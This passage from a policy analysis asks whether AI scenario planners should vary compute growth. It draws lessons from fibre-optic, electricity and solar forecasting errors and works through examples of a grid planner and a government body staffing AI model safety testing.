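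The belief spread by repetition. In *off-topic*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) quotes an April 1998 US Department of Commerce paper that gave an estimate by UUNET, a large network provider, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The department cited a paper by another company, Inktomi, which attributed the figure to a UUNET engineer. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, later wrote that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. In 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that the doubling proved fibre supply could not keep up with demand.

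Odlyzko explained in another post that for most of 1997 to 2001 the engineer and his colleague meant the capacity of UUNET's own network, not the traffic on the internet. It is similarly easy to confuse the different measures of compute.

More than a dozen companies built expensive networks relying on the claim, according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*. In *Dave Taht's question about all the redundant fiber*, Odlyzko gave his impression that much of the fibre from around 2000 was never used because better fibre reached the market, though he said he would like real data on this. Carriers later ran newer fibre through some of the empty conduits, so they did not waste all of the money. Barron's (2026) quotes a financial historian who calls such episodes "useful" bubbles because society can benefit from the infrastructure even when investors lose.

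Internet traffic was still doubling every year while these companies were overbuilding. They correctly expected very fast growth but got the rate wrong. A compute path can fail in the same way if the compute stock keeps growing, but much more slowly than a plan requires.

When the Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States at the end of 1998, traffic grew faster for a short time, then returned to its usual growth rate. This is one network, but it is slight evidence against the assumption in Europe 2031 that buyers will take every chip suppliers can make.

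Better figures were available at the time. *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, by Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, put growth in 1997 at about 100%. But carriers often treated their own traffic data as secret. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) reports that the industry turned to market analysts, who relied on data from carriers and equipment makers. AI scenarios partly share this problem because most of their writers rely on Epoch AI's estimates, though Epoch publishes its methods and error ranges.

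### Doubting a trend that lasts

The electricity forecasters later made the opposite mistake. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* finds that NERC had underestimated growth in summer peak demand in every forecast since 1983. Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand* reports that NERC admitted the error and promised new methods. NERC was still forecasting growth well below the rate of the previous ten years.

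*Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993) suggests that many utilities had a motive to keep their forecasts modestly low, because a higher forecast would have led regulators to press them to commit to plants that took years to build. Forecasts that are too low can do serious harm. In August 2020, a heatwave pushed California's demand above its planning targets and nearly half a million people lost power, though other factors also contributed to the blackouts.

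Forecasters of solar power underestimated a trend for much longer. *US EIA projected the future of electricity generation in 2001*, by the environmental scholar James Morton Turner (2022), looks back at a US government forecast for 2020, in which forecasters expected the new century to look much like the old one, with more coal. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist, writes that almost nobody foresaw how far the price of solar energy would fall after the late 2000s. The best-known example is the International Energy Agency's annual outlooks. For much of the 2010s, their main projections had yearly solar installations levelling off, while actual installations kept rising. A planner who doubted solar growth each year would have been wrong for over a decade.

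AI spending has also grown faster than analysts forecast. By August 2026, analysts' estimates of five companies' capex for the 2027 financial year had risen by an average of 183% from their first estimates, according to Barron's. The usual revision over the past decade was 33%.

| Company | Rise in analysts' estimate of 2027 capex |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% (from $82bn to $301bn) |
| Oracle | 262% |
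| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |

These revisions should make planners cautious about the bank forecasts of a plateau in 2028. If UBS raised its 2028 figure by the usual 33% and left its 2027 figure unchanged, growth in 2028 would be over 40% instead of 7%. This estimate is rough, because UBS counts more companies than Barron's does and may revise its 2027 figure too.

But the revisions don't show that spending growth is predetermined. Analysts who follow these companies for a living had to nearly triple their estimates, so spending that far ahead was highly uncertain, and the revisions happened to be upward. The comparison is also only between earlier and later forecasts for 2027, which hasn't happened yet and could still end with spending cuts.

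The electricity and fibre cases are reasons to include a path slower than the trend in a scenario set. The solar and capex cases are reasons to keep the trend and perhaps add a faster path, but none of the four cases supports using only one path.

### Do slower paths crowd out better scenarios?

A common objection to varying compute growth is that a scenario set has room for only a few branches. If planners cross two uncertainties to get four stories, compute would be one of the two, and they might have to drop who controls AI or whether countries cooperate.

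There is some evidence that adding scenarios takes a lot of extra work. Wack's team in France found that describing four scenarios in as much detail as one of Shell's normal plans would almost quadruple the team's work. But this is one team's experience from about 1970, and it applies to any added scenario. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding a scenario with different compute growth makes a set of scenarios less useful.

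Shell's response suggests that testing other assumptions can take much less work. Its planners later built flexible simulation models and found specialists who could quickly work out the effects of different assumptions. This approach suits a compute slowdown, because a planner can calculate much of its direct effect on chips, power and spending without writing a full story. Shell's "phantom" scenarios, which tested a late oil shock, did a similar job alongside the main set.

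Compute growth also affects many of the uncertainties that scenarios might leave out to make room for it. In GO-Science's Augmented Growth scenario, for example, a compute shortage is one reason people keep their jobs. A planner who assumes the same compute growth in every scenario may therefore also consider too narrow a range of outcomes for jobs.

Still, the objection is sometimes right. How much AI improves with extra compute may matter more than how much compute there is, so a set of scenarios that can vary only one of them should not automatically vary compute. If a plan works equally well at any rate of compute growth, adding scenarios with different rates would make the set longer without testing the plan.

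Another objection is that ministers who read a scenario in which AI slows down may decide they can wait. The worry is realistic, since Craig and colleagues describe officials who commission studies to gain time when every choice looks politically damaging. There appears to be no research on whether slow-growth scenarios lead governments to act later.

Forecasts of fast growth also help people with something to sell. Craig and colleagues say that the US Atomic Energy Commission designed a 1962 forecast of electricity demand to help sell nuclear plants. The head of Level 3 told analysts that fibre would run short, and the company stood to profit if they believed him. If planners remove slow-growth scenarios to prevent complacency, they make it easier to sell projects that depend on fast growth.

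A slow-growth scenario is harder to use as an excuse for not preparing when it includes numbers. Even if spending stays flat after 2028, the compute stock still grows about sevenfold by the end of 2030, and most estimates put AI only a year or two behind the trend by then. A minister could use that time to prepare, but it gives little reason to stop.

Considering a slow path can also lead to action that the trend alone would not suggest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends that utilities study a wide range of growth futures. If a new power plant is needed in seven out of nine, building it may be safe, and the utility can protect itself against the other two. It can ask data centres for deposits, or sign contracts that make them pay for power they reserved but did not use. A utility that expected every data centre to arrive on schedule would have much less reason to take these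 precautions.

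## How should a scenario builder choose and write in the treatment?

Whether compute growth needs its own branch depends on the decision that the scenarios serve, so a scenario builder should start there and turn to the evidence on compute afterwards. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the decision, the date by which someone has to make it, and the date when its results matter.
2. Choose the compute quantity that affects the decision, such as the power of nearby data centres or the size of the largest training runs.
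3. Apply the three-question test for predetermined elements to that quantity, one year at a time.
4. Work out what the decision maker would do if growth slowed, and whether that differs from the best choice on trend.
5. Pick a treatment, then publish the growth path and the conditions for dropping it.

In GO-Science's worksheet for testing policies against scenarios, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), the facilitator prominently displays the scoping question before the session begins. To help a scenario builder choose how to treat compute growth, that question needs a date, as in "How many AI testers should we employ in 2030?" rather than "How should we prepare for AI?"

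The choice of quantity matters because one kind of compute can slow while another keeps growing. A grid planner needs the peak electricity demand of the sites it will connect, which grows more slowly than compute because chips become more efficient. A labour ministry needs inference capacity, which limits how many AI systems can work at once. A safety regulator needs the training compute of new models and the number of developers making them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so the leading developers could keep increasing their compute for a few years after growth in the world's total slowed.

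A calculation is usually enough for the fourth step. Before writing any story, the builder can calculate how a slow path, such as Morgan Stanley's spending forecast, would affect the decision. It is worth doing the same for a faster path, since analysts have repeatedly underestimated AI spending. The builder can then use the answers to choose a treatment.

| Is growth nearly predetermined over the period that matters? | Would slower growth change the decision? | Treatment |
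|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fixed background |
| Yes | Only if it slowed unusually early or sharply | Conditional assumption, plus a shock |
| No | No | Fixed background, with a note that the plan also works on a slower path |
| No | Yes, but only through what AI can do | Ingredient of the capability axis |
| No | Yes, through power, money, chips or the number of developers | Separate branch |
| No | Yes, but the set has no room for another branch | Shock applied to every scenario |

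A ministry planning a school curriculum may care what AI can do in 2030 but not why, so its scenarios can treat compute as one of the factors behind a capability axis. The builder should still state the compute path assumed for each level of capability, so that readers can later tell whether that path has failed.

### Stopping the trend in every scenario

GO-Science recommends using shocks to test a trend without writing new scenarios. The three types of shock are the failure of a policy that people expect to work, the end of a trend that they expect to continue, and an event that they did not expect. Its example of a trend ending is the large technology companies losing their place at or near the frontier. A scenario builder can test compute growth in the same way.

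The planner interrupts the trend in each finished scenario and asks whether the shock makes some scenarios more or less likely, how it changes conditions and risks in the planner's sector, and what preparations would make the plan more resilient.

Suppose the largest cloud companies stop raising capex in 2028. GO-Science's Slow Burn would barely change, because it already has a market correction that year. In Augmented Growth, businesses are already short of compute, so the shortage would get worse and the economic boom would weaken. In Transformation Economy, companies could still replace staff with AI from 2029, but they would have fewer chips, so unemployment would probably rise more slowly. Take-Off depends on AI accelerating its own development. A capex plateau in 2028 might prevent that or come too late, so Take-Off would become less likely but still possible.

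The Department of Health and Social Care could have used this method when it left out the two slower scenarios. It would have needed to add a discussion of the trend stopping to each of the three scenarios it kept, but it would not have needed to write any new stories.

The method has two weaknesses for compute growth. GO-Science presents it as preparation for "low probability, high impact events", but a rough estimate from the track record puts the chance that the compute trend breaks within four years at one in five. A planner who treats a slowdown as an unlikely shock may give it too little attention. A shock also tests whether a plan survives a surprise, but doesn't describe the world after years of slower growth. In Slow Burn, developers shift from improving models to selling products and compete mainly on price, and only a full branch can show such gradual changes.

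### One path first, branches later

If companies have already committed to most of the compute growth up to a certain date, the scenario builder can use one growth path until then and branch afterwards.

When a scenario set should branch on compute depends on which quantity matters to it. On the spending paths considered earlier, the world's compute stock at the end of 2027 is 2.1 to 2.6 times its level at the end of 2026, a gap of about 20%. By the end of 2028 the range is 3.4 to 6.8 times, a factor of two. A scenario set that depends on the number of chips should therefore branch after 2027. One that depends on which buildings exist can wait until the end of 2028, because builders have already started on most of the large sites due by then.

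A branch with slow compute growth can separate from the shared path sooner than one with fast growth, because companies can cancel chip orders within months but take one to four years to build a large site. Europe 2031 allows for this construction delay in its epilogue.

For example, every scenario could have a compute stock at the end of 2027 that is 2.3 times the end-2026 level. One branch then keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and reaches about 40 times the end-2026 level by the end of 2030. Another follows Morgan Stanley's forecast and reaches 11 times. If a third branch has governments begin a large building programme in 2028, its extra compute should not appear before about 2030.

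The builder should also write down the event that separates the branches, such as a fall in AI developers' revenue or a conflict that stops chip exports. Without that event, readers have nothing to watch for, and the builder cannot work out what else would change.

### Making compute, money and prices agree

A branch with slower compute growth also needs different spending, prices and competitors. The simplest check is to multiply capex growth by the yearly gain in compute per dollar, about 1.3-fold, to get the growth in compute added each year. If capex is flat but companies add 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, compute per dollar must also rise 2.5-fold a year. The builder must either explain that gain or change one of the numbers.

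In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the researchers projected three paths for the number of large models developers would train, then checked them by adding up the electricity all the training runs would need. The total for 2030 was unreasonably high on two paths, so they reduced their assumed investment.

A scenario builder can roughly check a compute path by converting its hardware spending into power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of power for computing equipment. The highest of the three paths has a single cluster with $1 trillion of hardware in 2030, which would need about 38 GW, more than twice the 15.7 GW in all 99 data centres that Epoch AI covered at the end of November 2026. The researchers explain this path by investors believing that widespread automation is imminent and by developers bypassing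 red tape. A builder who doubts either explanation should use a smaller cluster.

The cost of using AI depends on why compute growth slows. If investors withdraw because customers are not paying enough, chips sit idle and the cost falls. If a war or a power shortage cuts supply, chips become scarce and the cost rises. A single slow-growth branch cannot have both effects at the same time. GO-Science's two slow scenarios differ in roughly this way, with price competition in Slow Burn and a compute shortage in Open Frontier.

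In Slow Burn, GO-Science lists compute constraints among the reasons AI progress slows, but also says that compute does not constrain adoption. Both can be true if developers cannot get enough chips for the largest training runs while businesses have plenty for everyday use. GO-Science does not say so, and a reader planning data centres would need to know.

GO-Science also used a more systematic check for its first set of scenarios. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13, from which experts chose five. A builder with four variables (compute, spending, prices and the number of competitors) has only six pairs to compare, and can check whether both values in each pair could hold in the same year.

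### Grid connections for 2028

A hypothetical regional grid planner has substation equipment on order and must decide in early 2027 whether to install it near a group of data centres or release it to a factory and a housing project. Existing substations can supply the data centres with up to 1.8 GW. Large transformers take 128 to 144 weeks to arrive, so replacement equipment ordered then would not arrive until 2029.

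The planner needs to estimate peak demand at these sites in 2028. Training compute does not matter, because the connection must carry the same peak whether the chips train models or run them. The sites have 0.8 GW of computing equipment running at the end of 2026, with another 0.6 GW due in 2027 and 0.6 GW in 2028. Cooling and other overheads add to this. Epoch AI assumes that peak demand is 1.2 times the power of the computing equipment for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others, so the planner uses 1.3.

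Developers have also asked to connect another 3 GW by 2028 at sites where construction has not started. These requests fail the first question because the cause has not happened yet, so the planner leaves them out. Even at the fastest construction speeds, work would have to begin by about autumn 2027 to meet the 2028 date. The planner will reconsider any site where work starts in time.

The buildings for the other 2 GW pass the test fairly well because most are already under way, but owners could still leave some of them empty. So the planner works out what would happen if companies filled only half the space opening in 2028, or if 40% of that year's capacity were late. The 40% is the midpoint of Sightline Climate's 30% to 50% estimate for late projects in 2026.

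| Case | Computing equipment at the end of 2028 | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| All capacity arrives on time | 2.0 GW | 2.6 GW |
| 40% of the 2028 capacity is late | 1.8 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Companies fill half the 2028 space | 1.7 GW | 2.2 GW |
| Both problems together | 1.6 GW | 2.1 GW |
| Spending collapses in early 2027: half the 2027 space and all the 2028 space stay empty | 1.1 GW | 1.4 GW |

The data centres need the equipment in every case except the collapse. A moderate slowdown reduces demand by about as much as ordinary construction delays would, and it does not change the decision. Peak demand would stay below 1.8 GW only if more than half of the planned additions did not arrive.

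The planner can therefore assume in every scenario that peak demand will be 2.1 to 2.6 GW at the end of 2028, and drop that assumption if more than half of the planned additions look likely to miss that date. The planner can then apply the collapse as a shock to each scenario. It would leave new equipment underused, but customers' required payments for reserved power would limit the cost.

A colleague buying electricity for the same sites should use average demand instead of the peak. Epoch AI reports that data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so a peak of 2.6 GW means average demand of about 1.6 to 2.1 GW.

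### Safety testing in 2030

Suppose a government body must test every new AI model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and has to decide how many testers to employ in 2030. Recruiting and training a specialist takes 18 months, and each test takes six people three months, or 1.5 person-years. These staffing figures are invented, but Epoch AI has projected the number of such models.

Its conservative, median and aggressive paths lead to about 10, 30 and 80 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and 61, 235 and 528 by 2030. Subtracting the 2027 total from the 2030 total and dividing by three gives the average number of new models each year. The table also shows a different rule, under which the body tests only models near the frontier, those with more than 10% of the compute of the largest run.

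| Path | Largest cluster in 2030 | New models above 10^26 FLOP a year, 2027–2029 | Testers needed | Models near the frontier in 2030 | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30bn | 17 | 26 | 3 | 5 |
| Median | $200bn | 68 | 102 | 11 | 17 |
| Aggressive | $1tn | 149 | 224 | 56 | 84 |

The scenario should treat compute growth in 2029 and 2030 as uncertain and give it separate branches, because companies have committed to little of it. With a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the testing body would need about four times as many testers on the median path as on the conservative one. If it hired for the conservative path and growth followed the median, most models would go untested. If it hired for the median path and growth was conservative, it would pay for about 75 people it did not need.

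The true numbers are probably higher than the table suggests. The projections count DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because R1 is V3 with further training, but a law might require a test of each. They also miss many smaller models. When Epoch AI made the projections, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable enough to count. If the largest runs reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, a model at 10^26 will be as far behind them as a model at 10^23 was behind the largest runs of 2025. The body might then have to test twice as many models as the table suggests.

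The three paths also differ in more than investment, because Epoch AI separately chose how many models developers would release and how many would be near the frontier. On the conservative path, it assumed that only one or two developers would keep paying for the largest clusters, which is how it got three models. GO-Science's Slow Burn has the opposite outcome, in which the American lead shrinks and open-weight models catch up.

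A slowdown in compute growth can bring more models near the frontier. A developer with 10% of the largest run's compute is about 1.4 years behind if the largest run grows fivefold a year, but 5.7 years behind if it grows 1.5-fold, so many more companies might count as near the frontier in the slower case. On the aggressive path, 18% of notable models are near the frontier. If that share applied to the 68 notable models released in 2030 on the conservative path, 12 would be near the frontier, about as many as on the median path. A body that tests only those models would then need about the same number of staff with or without a slowdown.

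Its scenario set therefore needs three branches after 2027: continued growth, slower growth with few developers, and slower growth with many. The aggressive path can serve as a shock to each branch. With the fixed threshold, the body needs at least 26 testers on every path, so it can recruit those in 2027 and decide at the end of 2028 whether to recruit the other 75 or so.

Both organisations would use the same evidence on compute growth. The grid planner's date is within the period that companies have mostly committed to, and only a collapse would change its choice. The testing body is planning for a year whose compute nobody has paid for yet, and its workload also depends on how many developers can still afford to compete.

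### Signposts and thresholds

A useful threshold lies between two outcomes that the builder wants to tell apart. It also has to allow for errors in the data, or an ordinary delay will look like a change of branch.

| Signpost | Source and updates | Latest reading | Sign of a slowdown | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex guidance of the four largest spenders | Company results, every quarter | Nearly 50% growth expected for 2027 | Growth below 20% planned for 2028 | Earliest signal, but prices and late deliveries distort it |
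| Chip shipments | Epoch AI's sales data, based on quarterly company accounts | New compute growing about 2.5-fold a year | Growth below 1.6-fold for two quarters in a row | Sound but late |
| Power of the largest site | Epoch AI's satellite and permit data, last updated on 23 November 2026 | 1,246 MW | No site above 1.6 GW at the end of 2028 | Dates slip, and many sites are missing |
| Largest training run | Epoch AI's model database, last updated on 24 November 2026 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, from July 2025 | None | Too incomplete to show a slowdown |

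The first two thresholds are consistent with each other. If capex grows 50%, it buys about 1.9 times as much new compute as the year before, and if capex stays flat, it buys 1.3 times as much. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1.6, which corresponds to capex growth of a little over 20%. Growth below these levels would be closer to a plateau than to the plans for 2027. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 14% growth in 2028 would fall below the capex threshold. UBS's 7% would too, unless analysts raised it by as much as they usually do.

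Changes show up slowly in chip shipments because each quarter's figure is compared with the one from a year earlier. If spending went flat after a period of 2.5-fold growth, yearly growth in new compute would drop below 1.6-fold in the third quarter and stay there in the fourth. A test that requires two quarters below that level would therefore take a year, plus a few weeks for companies to publish their accounts.

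Acting on a single quarter's data would be faster but less safe, because one quarter can be misleading. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in Google's TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which helps make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. A lull between generations of Nvidia's chips can look like a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* measures each chip by its peak rated speed, so the totals do not show whether buyers are using the chips.

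The threshold for the largest site starts from Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should have just under 2.3 GW in 2028. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time, so a reading between about 1.6 GW (2.3 divided by 1.4) and 2.3 GW could be due to measurement error.

A year without a new record site is not a sign that compute growth is slowing. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no other site to overtake Colossus 2 until October 2027, when Google's Goodnight would reach the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips. Two more sites were due to reach about 3.5 million and 3.7 million by the start of 2028.

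Site data also have gaps. In December 2026 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It added 13 sites between mid-September and the end of November, so builders should compare the same sites over time, because a rising total partly reflects better coverage. They should also expect delays, because Epoch AI records the earliest date a site might have reached each size. Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters is a poor substitute, since it was last updated in March.

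The estimate for the largest training run can support the trend but can't count against it, because without public estimates for the newest models, the lack of a new record doesn't show that growth has slowed. If the largest run grew fourfold a year after Grok 4, it would reach about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. At twofold a year, it would reach about 3 × 10^27. A credible estimate above 6 × 10^27 by then would favour continued growth at the faster rate.

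Comparing signposts helps to identify the kind of slowdown. If capex keeps rising while new compute slows, companies are probably paying higher prices or waiting for supplies. If both slow and chip rental prices fall, customers or investors are probably losing interest. A planner needs to know which is happening, because compute prices rise in the first branch and fall in the second.

The testing body may have to act before it has confirmation. If spending went flat at the start of 2028, companies' guidance would probably show it in February, but the chip data would not cross the threshold until early 2029, after the body's decision on its remaining testers. If it waited for the data, anyone it recruited in spring 2029 would not be ready until autumn 2030.
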